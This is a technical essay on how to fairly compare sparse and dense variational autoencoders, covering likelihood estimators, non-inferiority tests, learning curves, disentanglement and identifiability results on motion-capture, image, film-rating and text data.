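Kernel density estimation puts the smaller VAE 57 nats ahead of the larger one, while AIS puts it 286 nats behind. The importance-weighted bound ranks the two models correctly but overstates the gap at 340 nats, because it is 165 nats too low for the larger model and 219 too low for the smaller one. An estimator whose error varies that much between models could not reliably detect a difference of 10 or 15 nats between a sparse and a dense model.

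In *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models*, Bengio, Yao and Cho (2014) warned that comparisons are dangerous when the size of an estimator's error depends on the model. They were worried about AIS scores that are too high. This can happen in Boltzmann machines, where AIS estimates the constant that normalizes the likelihood. In a VAE, AIS estimates p(x) directly and errs on the low side. Estimates that are too low can also mislead. For three older kinds of network, AIS gave −57, −64 and −77 nats, while their own conservative estimator gave −325, −170 and −132, which reverses the ranking. They attribute the low scores to slow sampling, which is worst in well-trained models.

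Researchers can check AIS on simulated data. When the model generates an example, the factors behind it are known, and running AIS backwards from those factors gives an upper bound on the log-likelihood. The forward and backward results bracket the true value. Wu and colleagues found brackets narrower than 2 nats for five of their six models and about 10 nats for the sixth. The check carries over to real data only if the simulated data resemble them. Because an oi-VAE represents the brisk walk so badly, a check on poses it simulated would be weak evidence of how accurate AIS is on that walk.

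An upper bound for real data would be more useful, because a model certainly fits better if its lower bound is above the other model's upper bound. *Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* (Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds from the spread of the importance weights. In the simplest case, where the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the ELBO is too low by σ²/2, so a standard deviation of 4 nats makes it 8 nats too low. Anyone comparing two VAEs can calculate this spread with little computation, and a much larger spread for one model suggests that its ELBO is looser.

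For an ordinary VAE, the bounds were tighter than those of an earlier method on 96% of MNIST digits, but on only 0.6% of photographs of house numbers and 0.2% of faces. Mazur and colleagues also caution that their results may not be strict bounds, because they compute them from sample averages. For small models of poses or gene activity, AIS still seems the best choice. With the settings of Wu and colleagues, it takes more than a million evaluations of the decoder's gradient per test example, which is feasible for a small decoder and a few hundred frames.

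### Training terms do not belong in the test score

The group lasso penalty and the prior on the decoder weights affect which weights an oi-VAE learns, but after training they don't affect the probability the model assigns to a new pose. Including them in the test score would penalize the sparse model for its links and leave the dense model's score unchanged. The penalty per frame would also depend on the size of the test set. For example, a total penalty of 500 nats is 5 nats per frame with 100 test frames and 0.05 with 10,000.

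Some VAEs multiply the KL term by a weight during training, often to encourage disentangled factors. If the test score included the same weight, models A and B from the single-angle example could score differently even though they define the same distribution. Model A scores −1.42 at any weight, while model B scores −0.27 with a weight of 0.5 and −8.33 with a weight of 4. Their scores match only when the weight is 1. With a weight below 1, the score isn't even a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

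The KL weight used in training can indirectly affect the test score even when the score leaves it out. Training with a weight of 4 pushes the encoder's distribution closer to the prior than the true posterior is, so the model's ordinary ELBO will be loose. One solution is to freeze the decoder and train a new encoder with a weight of 1 before testing. AIS from the prior avoids the problem. Cremer and colleagues also varied the weight in training, raising it from 0 to 1 over the first 400 passes through the digits, and then scored their models with the standard bounds.

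### One overconfident variable can decide the comparison

Even an exact log-likelihood can be a fragile measure when the data are continuous. If a model predicts an angle with error e and noise of standard deviation σ, the angle contributes

−ln( σ√(2π) ) − e² / (2σ²)

Suppose the error is 0.1. With σ = 0.1 the contribution is about 0.9 nats, and with σ = 0.001 it is about −4,994. The two models predict the same value and differ only in their predicted uncertainty. If the prediction had been exact, the overconfident model would have scored 4.6 nats more than the one with σ = 0.1, so it would need more than 1,000 exact predictions to offset this one error.

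With smaller noise, the penalty for an error quickly becomes enormous. A single angle with σ = 0.0001 and an error of 0.621 contributes about −19.3 million nats, enough to account for the brisk-walk score of any one of the models that Ainsworth and colleagues trained on ten walks.

The choice of noise model can also produce large apparent gains. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel the same fixed variance, and their VAE with 50 factors reached 991 nats. When they let the variances depend on the factors, a VAE scored at least 2,200 nats. They point out that such a model can gain simply by learning that pixels at the edge of the image are always close to zero. If a sparse model had flexible variances and a dense one had a fixed variance, the difference in their scores would be far larger than any plausible effect of sparsity.

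Both models should use the same noise distribution and the same lower limit on its variance. The precision of the measurements is a sensible guide to that limit, since there is no need to predict a joint angle more precisely than the cameras recorded it. A distribution with heavier tails than the normal would also reduce the penalty for large errors. Reporting each variable's contribution to the difference in fit helps readers see whether the sparse model fits better on most joints or only on a single toe joint.

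The data also have to be in the same form for both models. Multiplying an angle by 10 lowers its log density by 2.3 nats, although only the units have changed. For black-and-white images, the score depends on the rule for turning grey pixels black or white. One of the VAEs that Burda and colleagues trained scored −86.8 nats when they made each pixel black or white at random, with probabilities set by its grey level. It scored −88.7 with a fixed set of black-and-white images, for which they also used fewer training images. The difference is about as large as the improvement from their new training method, although that method scored better under both rules.

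### A recording is one observation

Because successive frames are so alike, a model that predicts one of them badly probably predicts the next one badly too, and they don't count as two independent tests. When m frames from each recording have errors with a correlation of r, N frames carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten recordings of 380 frames contain 3,800 frames. If the difference between two models has a correlation of 0.5 within a recording, those frames are worth about 20 independent ones. An analysis that treated them as 3,800 would report an error bar about 14 times too small.

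The safest course is to average the difference over each recording and treat the averages as the data. A claim about people in general has to count each person as one observation, so the walking data, which all come from one person, contain only one. The same reasoning applies to cells from one patient or paragraphs from one document.

A model's score also varies with its random starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of training recordings. Wu and colleagues report intervals of about ±6 to ±7 nats for their VAEs on 1,000 test digits, but those intervals reflect only the choice of test digits. They trained one network of each kind, so their results don't show how much the scores would change with another training run.

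Results from Burda and colleagues give a small indication of how much scores vary between training runs. Their new training method is identical to ordinary VAE training when k = 1, and one such pair of models, trained on handwritten characters from many alphabets, scored −107.58 and −107.56. The difference of 0.02 nats is reassuring, but one pair is too few to estimate the variation, and the models had more than 24,000 training images. Runs with only one or two walks to learn from could differ much more.

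A good experiment repeats training with several seeds and several choices of training recordings, but these repetitions don't create new test data. Ten seeds tested on the same ten recordings give 100 scores from only ten recordings, so one would average each recording's scores over seeds and report the spread between seeds separately. Different splits of the same recordings also share much of their training data, so their results are more alike than those of independent experiments.

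### The dense baseline deserves the same tuning

Developers usually spend more effort on the model they invented than on its competitor. Suppose several versions of a model are equally good, and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 nats. The best of three versions will score on average 8.5 nats higher than a single version. If a researcher tries three sizes of sparse model but only one dense model, and highlights the best sparse result, the sparse model starts with that advantage.

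Both models should get the same number of tuning trials, and the dense model's trials should include different numbers of factors, weight penalties and stopping times to limit overfitting. Otherwise, a sparse model may win on small datasets only because the dense one was not regularized. Unequal tuning is less worrying when it works against the new method. Burda and colleagues chose their learning-rate schedule in preliminary experiments with an ordinary VAE and then used it for their own method, so the schedule is unlikely to explain why their method did better.

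These choices need validation data separate from the test data. If the experimenter picks the penalty strength by looking at test scores, the winning score is partly luck. Wu and colleagues divided MNIST into 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. Each movement recording has to go entirely into one of these parts, because consecutive frames are so similar that training on frame 100 is nearly the same as training on frame 101.

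The score used on the validation data to decide when to stop training matters too. *VampPrior Unleashed* reports results from the point in training where the validation ELBO was highest, a common rule that takes little compute. But when Wu and colleagues tracked their larger VAE through training, the importance-weighted bound began to fall after 200 passes through the data while the AIS estimate held steady, because the encoder was overfitting and the decoder was not. A stopping rule that relies on the encoder could end such a model's training too early and leave it with a worse decoder.

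### Comparing the models recording by recording

Some recordings, such as those with an unusual gait, are harder for every model and lower both scores. Subtracting the dense model's score from the sparse model's score on each recording removes this shared effect. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 40 nats per frame across recordings, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.97, the differences have a standard deviation of only about 10. With ten recordings, the standard error of the mean difference is then about 3 nats per frame, compared with about 18 if the two sets of scores were treated as unrelated.

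Now suppose the sparse model scores an average of 6 nats per frame less than the dense one across ten test recordings, and the differences have a standard deviation of 10 nats. The two-sided 95% interval for the mean difference runs from about −13.2 to 1.2. Because the interval includes zero, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. This doesn't show that the models fit equally well, because the data are just as compatible with a loss of 12 nats as with no loss. The true difference may be small, or there may be too few recordings to detect it.

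Showing that interpretability does not worsen held-out fit requires a test that assumes the sparse model is meaningfully worse unless the data show otherwise. Drug trials use such a test, called a non-inferiority test, to show that a cheaper treatment is not meaningfully worse than the standard one. Researchers fix a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest loss they would accept as unimportant, and then check whether the data rule out a larger loss. Only losses matter here, so a one-sided limit is appropriate. In the example, the one-sided 95% lower limit is −11.8 nats, so the sparse model passes with a margin of 15 nats and fails with a margin of 10.

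The two kinds of test respond to more data in opposite ways. Here the mean difference stays at −6 and the standard deviation at 10, and only the number of test recordings changes:

| Test recordings | Two-sided 95% interval | Significant difference? | One-sided lower limit | Passes margin of 10? | Passes margin of 15? |
|---:|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 4 | −21.9 to 9.9 | no | −17.8 | no | no |
| 10 | −13.2 to 1.2 | no | −11.8 | no | yes |
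| 40 | −9.2 to −2.8 | yes | −8.7 | yes | yes |

With four recordings, the two models do not differ significantly, but the sparse model could still be much worse. With 40, the sparse model is significantly worse, but it passes both margins because the data now show that the loss is fairly small. If the absence of a significant difference were taken as evidence of equal fit, an experimenter would have the best chance of finding equal fit by collecting as little data as possible.

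The margin must suit the model's intended use. If the noise variances match the actual errors, a loss of 10 nats over 59 joint angles corresponds to errors about 18% larger, and a loss of 15 nats to errors about 29% larger. Both losses might be acceptable for describing how limbs move together but too large for designing a prosthetic knee. The margin also depends on the dataset. For black-and-white MNIST digits, Wu and colleagues regard a single nat as a large difference, since it was about half the gap between a leading model that ignored the layout of the pixels and one that used it. Another option is to require the sparse model to keep, say, 90% of the dense model's advantage over a simple normal distribution with no latent factors. All these margins cover only likelihood, which is a poor guide to sample quality.

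These intervals assume that the differences are roughly normal, but overconfident variables can make them far from normal. If the sparse model is 5 nats better on nine recordings and 5,000 worse on the tenth, it is about 496 nats worse on average, yet the 95% interval runs from about −1,628 to 637 and a conventional test again finds no significant difference. The sparse model would fail any reasonable non-inferiority test, but the average would not show that it did better on nine of the ten recordings. With so few recordings, a paper has room to print all ten differences.

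## Does a sparse model predict better when training data are scarce?

A non-inferiority test compares two models trained on the same amount of data, and its result can reverse when that amount changes. Developers of sparse models often expect their models to have the largest advantage on small datasets. To check this, an experimenter needs a learning curve for each model, which shows how well the model fits held-out data as the training set grows.

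### Bias, variance and the size of the training set

Removing links tends to raise bias (the error from ruling out real links) and lower variance (the error from fitting chance patterns in a limited sample).

Suppose a researcher wants to predict people's walking speed from 29 measurements, one for each joint. The measurements are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the noise in the speed also has variance 1. A dense model estimates the effects of all 29 measurements from n examples by least squares. Each estimate has a variance of about 1/n, so together they add 29/n to the expected squared error of a new prediction. A sparse model estimates five effects and sets the other 24 to zero. Its estimates add only 5/n, but the missing effects add a squared bias, say 0.1. The expected squared error beyond the noise is then

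dense: 29/n

sparse: 5/n + 0.1

| Training examples | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.150 |
| 240 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.105 |

The curves cross at 240 examples, where 24/n equals 0.1. If the 24 missing effects are all the same size, each has a square of 1/240, which is also the variance of its estimate at n = 240. With fewer examples, estimating each effect adds more error than ignoring it. When the noise variance is known, the sparse model's log-likelihood per example is 0.19 nats higher than the dense model's at n = 50 and about 0.04 nats lower at n = 1,000.

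The formulas are approximations that get worse as n approaches 29. With normally distributed measurements drawn at random, the exact crossing is at 270 examples. The crossing point also depends heavily on the bias. If the 24 missing effects are zero, the sparse model never falls behind, although its lead of 24/n shrinks as n grows. If their squares add up to 1, the approximate curves cross at 24 examples, which is too few for least squares to estimate 29 effects.

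This example assumes that the five effects to keep are known in advance. An oi-VAE has to learn its links from the same data it uses to estimate their strength, which is hardest when data are scarce. With 50 examples, the error in each estimated effect has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest of 24 such errors is typically about 0.31, so the model can easily drop a real effect of 0.2 and keep one that doesn't exist. With 1,000 examples, the largest error is typically about 0.07, which is too small to cause this mistake.

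Selection also favours estimates that are too large. In the extreme case where all 29 effects are zero and the model keeps the five largest estimates, its excess error is about 17/n instead of 5/n, because the largest estimates are also the largest errors. A group lasso counteracts this by shrinking the effects it keeps, but that biases its estimates of the real ones. Choosing the penalty strength also requires setting aside validation data from an already small dataset.

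### factVAE with and without its sparsity penalty

A fair test of this mechanism changes only the sparsity. The oi-VAE comparison on walking data also changed the decoders. But in *Disentangled VAE Representations for Multi-Aspect and Missing Data*, Ainsworth, Foti and Fox (2018) trained a related model, factVAE, with and without its penalty.

factVAE divides the body into five groups: the two arms, the two legs, and a core made up of the back and head. Each group has its own decoder, as in an oi-VAE, and also its own encoder. For each factor, group g's encoder returns a mean μ_g and a precision Λ_g, which is the inverse of the variance. The model multiplies these distributions together with the prior, which gives

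Λ = 1 + Σ Λ_g

μ = (Σ Λ_g μ_g) / Λ

If the left arm gives a factor a mean of 2 with precision 3, the left leg gives it a mean of 1 with precision 1, and the other groups have precision 0, the combined precision is 5 and the combined mean is 1.4. A group with zero precision has no influence, so the model can also work when groups are missing. The group lasso groups the weights that carry a factor into a group's decoder with the weights that set that group's precision for the factor, so both sets reach zero together.

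Ainsworth and colleagues trained factVAE on 1, 2, 5 and 10 walks and scored it on one held-out walking sequence. They also tested JMVAE+, their extension of an earlier model that averages the groups' encoder distributions instead of multiplying them. These are the test log-likelihoods:

| Model | 1 walk | 2 walks | 5 walks | 10 walks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| factVAE with penalty (λ = 1) | −555 | 9 | −13 | 83 |
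| factVAE without penalty (λ = 0) | −600 | −117 | −21 | 89 |
| JMVAE+ | −620 | −166 | −77 | 54 |

The penalty improves the score by 45 nats when the model is trained on one walk, 126 on two and 8 on five, and worsens it by 6 on ten. Apart from the small gain with one walk, this is roughly what we would expect from bias and variance. The oi-VAE's learning curve on the ordinary walk was similar from two walks onwards, but with one walk its sparse model did worse than the dense one. Both experiments use the same motion-capture database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

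The penalized model's score falls from 9 to −13 nats as the number of walks rises from two to five, while the unpenalized model's score rises by 96 nats. The fall is most likely due to variation between training runs or between choices of walks, which the table doesn't report. If chance can produce a 22-nat difference, the gaps of 8 and 6 nats at five and ten walks can't show whether the penalty helps. The penalized model's lead at two walks is harder to attribute to chance. Even if its typical score there were only −13, it would still be 104 nats ahead, unless the unpenalized model had an unusually bad run.

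With more data, factVAE does well mainly because of features other than its sparsity penalty. Without any penalty, it still beats JMVAE+ by 56 nats after five walks and by 35 after ten.

The fixed value of λ may have disadvantaged the penalized model on larger datasets. In the regression example, an effect is worth keeping once its square exceeds 1/n, so the cutoff should fall as the dataset grows. The published factVAE algorithm weighs λ against the objective for one pose at a time, so the penalty is as strong with ten walks as with one. Choosing λ separately at each dataset size, and tuning the unpenalized model equally, would give a better learning curve.

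Any sensible penalty should leave some links between factors and groups in place. Ainsworth and colleagues found that most factors affected only a few groups, but two factors that tracked the position in the stride affected more. Walking moves the whole body, so a penalty strong enough to cut those links would have introduced bias.

### Stronger regularization on small datasets

Sparsity is one restriction that researchers use to make VAEs more interpretable. Another is a larger weight, usually called β, on the KL term. By the reasoning above, a large β should help most on small datasets.

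In *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs*, Bozkurt, Brooks and colleagues (2019) tested this with more than 6,000 VAEs. Their main dataset contains 163,840 images of a J-shaped block that varies in colour, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They tried 12 values of β between 0.001 and 5 and trained each model five times from different starting weights.

With about 82,000 training images, the models showed no sign of memorizing their training data. With about 16,000, the effect of β depended on network depth. In one-layer networks, lowering β first reduced the reconstruction error on test images and then raised it somewhat, as expected from the bias-variance tradeoff. In three-layer networks, test reconstructions generally kept improving as β fell. Both the ordinary ELBO and the estimated log-likelihood were best at β = 0.1, so this improvement isn't only the usual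 effect of a low KL weight on reconstruction scores. The deeper models memorized training images when β was large, which is where one would least expect it.

To explain this, Bozkurt and colleagues split the average KL term into two parts:

average KL term = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the information the factors carry about the image, and q(z) is the distribution of the factors over the whole training set. When β falls below 1, the information reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of training images, which is about 9.7 nats for 16,000 images. But test fit continued to improve down to β = 0.1. This improvement was attributed to weakening the other part, which forces q(z) to follow a normal distribution. If the data fall into separate clusters, a normal q(z) requires the decoder to change abruptly between neighbouring regions of the factor space.

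These experiments measure generative fit but don't test sparse decoders. They are evidence against the argument that any restriction must help when data are scarce. A restriction that suits the data badly can make a model worse on a small dataset, and a sparse decoder with the wrong groups could fail for the same reason.

Results on a scientific problem fit the usual expectation better. *Variational Encoder-Decoders for Learning Latent Representations of Physical Systems* (2024) reports that, with 10,000 training examples, a KL weight of zero gave the lowest test error for every number of factors tried, from 50 to 200. With 5,000 examples, a weight of zero did not always give the lowest error, which suggests that some regularization helped on the smaller dataset. The test error is a squared reconstruction error, so it can't show which KL weight gives the best likelihood.

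### When some combinations never appear in training

The regression example assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Training data can also be scarce because whole kinds of example are missing, as when an oi-VAE trained mainly on ordinary and slow walks has to predict a brisk one. Adding more recordings of ordinary and slow walks helps little in that case.

Bozkurt and colleagues separated the two problems by reducing their training sets in two ways. In some, they drew fewer images at random from the full range of factor values, so that test images lay further from their nearest training image. In others, they narrowed the range of factor values, which reduced the number of images without spreading them out. Among the narrowed datasets, size made little difference to test fit, and the smallest gave a marginally better fit than the rest.

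They also divided the full dataset like a five-dimensional checkerboard, with about 82,000 images for training and 82,000 for testing. Each factor value in the test images also appeared in the training images, but never in the same combination. The models generalized about as well as those trained on 16,000 random images, so removing combinations did about as much harm as discarding four fifths of the training data.

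Supporters of disentangled representations hoped that representing factors separately would solve this problem. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned the factors should be able to combine familiar values in new ways. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a VAE reconstructed kinds of digit missing from its training data, such as a thick 7 or a narrow 0. But the paper did not compare models with different levels of disentanglement, so an entangled VAE might have done equally well.

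Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, made that comparison. They used dSprites, a set of images in which a square, ellipse or heart varies in size, rotation and position, and left out progressively more of it:

- **One combination of all the factors.** The training data lack only small ellipses near the bottom right corner at certain rotations. This is one of the 243 cells obtained by splitting each of the five factors into three ranges.
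- **Every combination of some factors.** The training data contain no squares on the right-hand side, although they have squares on the left and other shapes on the right. This removes about a sixth of the images.
- **A range of one factor.** The training data contain no shapes at all on the right, so the model must extrapolate beyond the positions it has seen.

All the models could reconstruct the missing small ellipses, but none could reliably reconstruct the images in the other two tests, regardless of how well a VAE had disentangled its factors. When the target was a square on the right, the more entangled models tended to put a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values. This decoder achieved a better reconstruction likelihood than the other models but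 still could not draw the missing combination. The likelihood can improve in this case because it is averaged over pixels, even if the feature under test remains wrong.

They then trained a model to copy one property, such as shape, from one image to another, which requires it to control each factor separately. Its reconstructions are measured by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The disentanglement score has a maximum of 1.

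| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Training images | Left-out images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| Every combination of some factors | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A range of one factor | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The left-out images in the top row score better than the training images, perhaps only because small ellipses have few pixels for the model to get wrong. The other two rows show large failures in models with fairly well separated factors.

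In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of the failure. In models that separated their factors almost perfectly, the encoder placed unseen combinations in the wrong part of the factor space, often on top of combinations seen in training. The decoder that received the true factors also failed. Together, these results suggest that the encoder and decoder both depend on similarity to their training images. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) likewise found that encoders were unreliable on unfamiliar data, however well they disentangled the factors.

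Tonnaer (2023), in *Linearly Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representations and their Out-of-Distribution Behaviour*, reached a slightly more hopeful conclusion about encoders than Montero and colleagues did. The thesis compares ordinary disentangling VAEs with a model that also learns from a few labelled transformations, such as a known rotation between two images. That model's encoder often placed unseen combinations of factors sensibly, even when the decoder could not generate them. The labels may explain the difference, since they give the encoder direct information about how the factors change.

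The decoder's failures still affected the fit. Tonnaer found that the gap between the average ELBO on training images and on left-out combinations widened as more combinations were left out. The model with labelled transformations had some advantage on one of the four datasets. The thesis confirms that, on dSprites and a set of coloured three-dimensional shapes, generalization is mostly limited to the easiest cases and seems largely independent of disentanglement.

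Some models do fill larger gaps. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes a VAE that was trained on images with no circle in the middle but generalized almost perfectly to that region. The task was easy in that all the objects were circles and only their position varied. Recent papers still disagree about the general case. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites studies on both sides, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalization unclear.

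These experiments mostly concern dense decoders. A sparse decoder might do better when different factors affect different parts of the output. Suppose one factor moves only the arms and another moves only the legs. If the training data show raised arms and bent knees but never both together, the model can still generate the combination, because the leg factor has no effect on the arm decoder. Sparsity doesn't guarantee this for the shape and position of a square, because both affect the same pixels.

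The same independence also allows poses that are missing from the data for good reason, like the one with both legs swung forward. The data don't show whether a combination is missing because nobody recorded it or because it is impossible. This problem also arises in Tonnaer's work on anomaly detection, since a useful detector should give low likelihood to a defective product but not to one that is unusual but good.

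### Learning another task from the factors

Much of the evidence people cite for the data efficiency of disentangled models comes from studies in which only labels are scarce. Researchers train a VAE on plenty of unlabelled images, then train a classifier on its encoder's output using few labels. They report the classifier's accuracy, which doesn't measure how well the VAE fits new images.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports a large study of this kind. The study measured efficiency as a classifier's accuracy at recovering the true factors with 100 labelled examples, divided by its accuracy with 10,000. More disentangled representations were not reliably more efficient. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reaches the same conclusion, but finds that disentanglement correlates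 with higher accuracy on some datasets.

The ratio of accuracy with less data to accuracy with more can favor the worse classifier. A classifier that improves from 60% to 80% with more data scores 0.75, while one that improves from 45% to 50% scores 0.90, even though it is less accurate with both amounts. For someone with only 100 labels, the accuracy at 100 labels would be more useful than the ratio.

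van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, did find an advantage on a harder task. They created puzzles with a 3 × 3 grid of images, one of them missing, and six possible answers. To choose correctly, a network must work out which properties stay constant along each row. They trained 360 VAEs of several disentangling kinds and 3,600 reasoning networks on the resulting representations. Networks with more disentangled inputs learned faster over the first 20,000 training steps, but by 100,000 steps there was no longer a strong correlation between disentanglement and accuracy. By then, accuracy depended more on how well the VAE could reconstruct its images.

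"Few samples" still means many puzzles here. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps used 640,000, and even the earliest measurement came after 32,000 puzzles. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with weakly supervised VAEs and also found a benefit only at low sample sizes. Both results suggest that representing factors separately makes some tasks quicker to learn, but neither study trained the VAEs on fewer images.

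Classifiers also do poorly on combinations missing from the training data. In *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023), a classifier used the representation from a β-VAE, a VAE with a raised KL weight, to identify both the shape and the size of objects in dSprites. On a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero, it scored 89.44% on a random test set and 0.00% on new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes. Results on other tasks were less uniform. In images of a robot arm holding objects, accuracy for shape alone fell only from 90.53% to 89.00%, while accuracy for size fell from 77.44% to 3.66%.

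## Does the result hold for other sparse models and other data?

The walking data suit oi-VAE well because a body divides into joints. Film ratings and word counts have no such obvious groups. Moran and colleagues built their sparse VAE for data of this kind and compared it with an ordinary dense VAE, oi-VAE, and a model that makes the code sparse instead of the decoder. In their tests, the sparse VAE predicts slightly better than the dense VAE, and oi-VAE does worse than both.

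### A mask for every feature

In a sparse VAE, each observed variable, or feature, has its own list of weights w_j, with one weight per factor. The model multiplies the factors by these weights before decoding them:

x_j ~ N( f_j(w_j ⊙ z), σ_j² )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and f_j is output j of a single network shared by all the features. If a film's weights are (0.8, 0, 0), they mask the second and third factors, so the network receives only the first factor when it predicts that film.

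An ordinary lasso penalizes every weight at the same rate, so a penalty strong enough to remove weak links also shrinks strong ones. The sparse VAE uses a spike-and-slab lasso prior, which mixes two distributions centred on zero. The narrow one, the spike, has a high penalty rate λ₀ and is meant for links that should vanish. The wide one, the slab, has a low rate λ₁ and is meant for real links. The effective penalty rate on a weight is

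λ₁p + λ₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the weight came from the slab, given its current size. Suppose λ₀ is 10, λ₁ is 1, and the spike and slab are equally likely beforehand. A weight of 0.1 then has a rate of about 8.2, while a weight of 1 has a rate of about 1.0. Training pushes small weights hard towards zero and mostly leaves large ones alone. The model also learns what share of the features each factor affects, so a factor for action films can have more links than one for an obscure genre, and a surplus factor can lose all its links.

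Moran and colleagues describe updating the masks by gradient steps, without the proximal step that gives an oi-VAE its exact zeros, so an absent link may be a nonzero weight too small to matter. Their objective also has no penalty on the network's own weights, so the masks can shrink while those weights grow to compensate. An oi-VAE limits this rescaling with a prior on its later weights.

The masks also make the model more flexible. If every mask weight is 1, the sparse VAE is an ordinary VAE with the same network, so it includes the dense baseline as a special case. With other weights, each feature gets its own version of the network's hidden layers, which an ordinary VAE can't provide. The argument that the best dense model must fit at least as well as the best sparse one therefore doesn't apply. If the sparse VAE fits better, the cause could be this extra flexibility or the sparsity.

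### Two anchor features per factor

Moran and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the data determine the factors of a sparse model. One assumption is that each factor has at least two anchor features, which depend on that factor alone and respond to it in the same way. In text, an anchor feature would be a word that people use for only one topic. Nobody needs to know in advance which features are anchors.

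Suppose two identical sensors measure each knee, and each knee has its own factor with variance 1. If the two factors have a correlation of 0.6, sensors on the same knee have a covariance of 1, while sensors on different knees have a covariance of 0.6. With enough data, we can use these covariances to tell which sensors share a factor. Replacing the two factors with mixtures of them would leave at least one new factor without a sensor that depends on it alone, so the assumption rules out the rotations that leave the likelihood unchanged.

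One of the proof's two steps shows that if the anchors are known, any two solutions with equal likelihood must predict the same value for each anchor. Because each anchor depends on a single factor, that factor in one solution must be a function of the same factor in the other. The factors are then identifiable up to reordering and a separate, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each one. This step is most convincing when the response is one-to-one. If a sensor records z², then z and −z give the same expected reading, so that sensor alone can't determine the sign.

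The other step shows that the covariances of the features reveal the anchors, which takes two more assumptions:

- An anchor's covariance with another anchor for the same factor must be larger than its covariance with any other feature.
- Each factor's variance must be larger than its covariance with any other factor. This would fail if every news article about sport also discussed politics and vice versa, because words about sport would then go with words about politics as closely as with each other.

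The theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent, but it compares only solutions that satisfy the anchor assumption, so a dense decoder that violates the assumption could still fit equally well. To show that the sparse VAE recovers the true factors, Moran and colleagues also assume unlimited data, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, and training that finds the best possible ELBO. In practice, a Gaussian encoder rarely matches the posterior of a nonlinear decoder exactly, and training may stop at a poorer solution.

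Photographs don't fit the model because it uses the same mask for every example. A dog's ear can appear almost anywhere in a photograph, so a factor for ears would need links to nearly every pixel, and the same pixel could show an ear in one picture and grass in the next. Few pixels, if any, could be anchors. A gene or a film is the same feature in every example, although it may still depend on more than one factor.

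Sparsity is also not the only way to make factors identifiable. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) proves that a broad class of models, including commonly used VAE decoders, is identifiable without labels or other side information.

### A simulation outside the theorem's assumptions

Moran and colleagues tested recovery on simulated data with two factors and seven features. The average values of the features were

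z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂

They generated 1,000 examples from two factors with a correlation of 0.6, then trained a sparse VAE and an ordinary VAE with five factors each. The sparse VAE removed the three surplus factors and recovered the two real ones. The ordinary VAE recovered z₂ fairly well but not z₁.

The simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because no two features respond to the same factor in the same way. Even the responses of the first two differ twofold. The covariance rule would also fail, because the first feature has a covariance of 2 with the second, which shares its factor, but 3 with the fifth, which depends on the other factor. Putting the features on a common scale would fix this comparison, since the correlations are 0.77 and 0.49. The simulation is therefore evidence that the method can work where the theorem doesn't apply. That is useful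 for real data, where nobody can check the assumptions.

A repeat of the experiment used factor correlations from 0 to 0.8, with 25 datasets for each. The sparse VAE matched the true factors better than the ordinary VAE throughout and had a lower squared error on held-out data. Its recovery of the factors was stable up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined.

Moran and colleagues also ran the sparse VAE with λ₀ and λ₁ both set to 0.001, which almost removes the penalty but keeps the masks. Its squared error and its recovery of the factors were only slightly worse. They explain that the masks tend to become somewhat sparse even with little penalty. If so, the design of the decoder accounts for much of the improvement in these simulations. They don't report the same comparison on real data, where it would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of the extra flexibility.

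### Film ratings and abstracts

The two main tests on real data use film ratings from MovieLens and abstracts from PeerRead, a collection of scientific papers. For MovieLens, Moran and colleagues recorded whether each of 100,000 users had given each of the 300 most-rated films at least four stars. For PeerRead, they counted the 500 most common words in about 11,000 abstracts, after removing very rare words and those found in nearly every abstract.

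The table gives their held-out negative log-likelihoods (lower is better), averaged over five splits of the data, with standard deviations in brackets. Recall@5 measures how well a model ranks held-out films (higher is better). Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) is a linear method that represents each user or document as a sum of non-negative parts.

| Model | MovieLens | MovieLens Recall@5 | PeerRead |
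|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 (2.1) | 0.98 | 245.0 (2.0) |
| VAE | 175.9 (2.4) | 0.97 | 252.6 (1.4) |
| β-VAE, β = 2 | 178.2 (2.4) | 0.95 | 254.5 (3.0) |
| Variational sparse coding | 192.2 (2.3) | 0.79 | 252.9 (2.0) |
| NMF | 198.6 (2.5) | 0.90 | 267.2 (1.0) |
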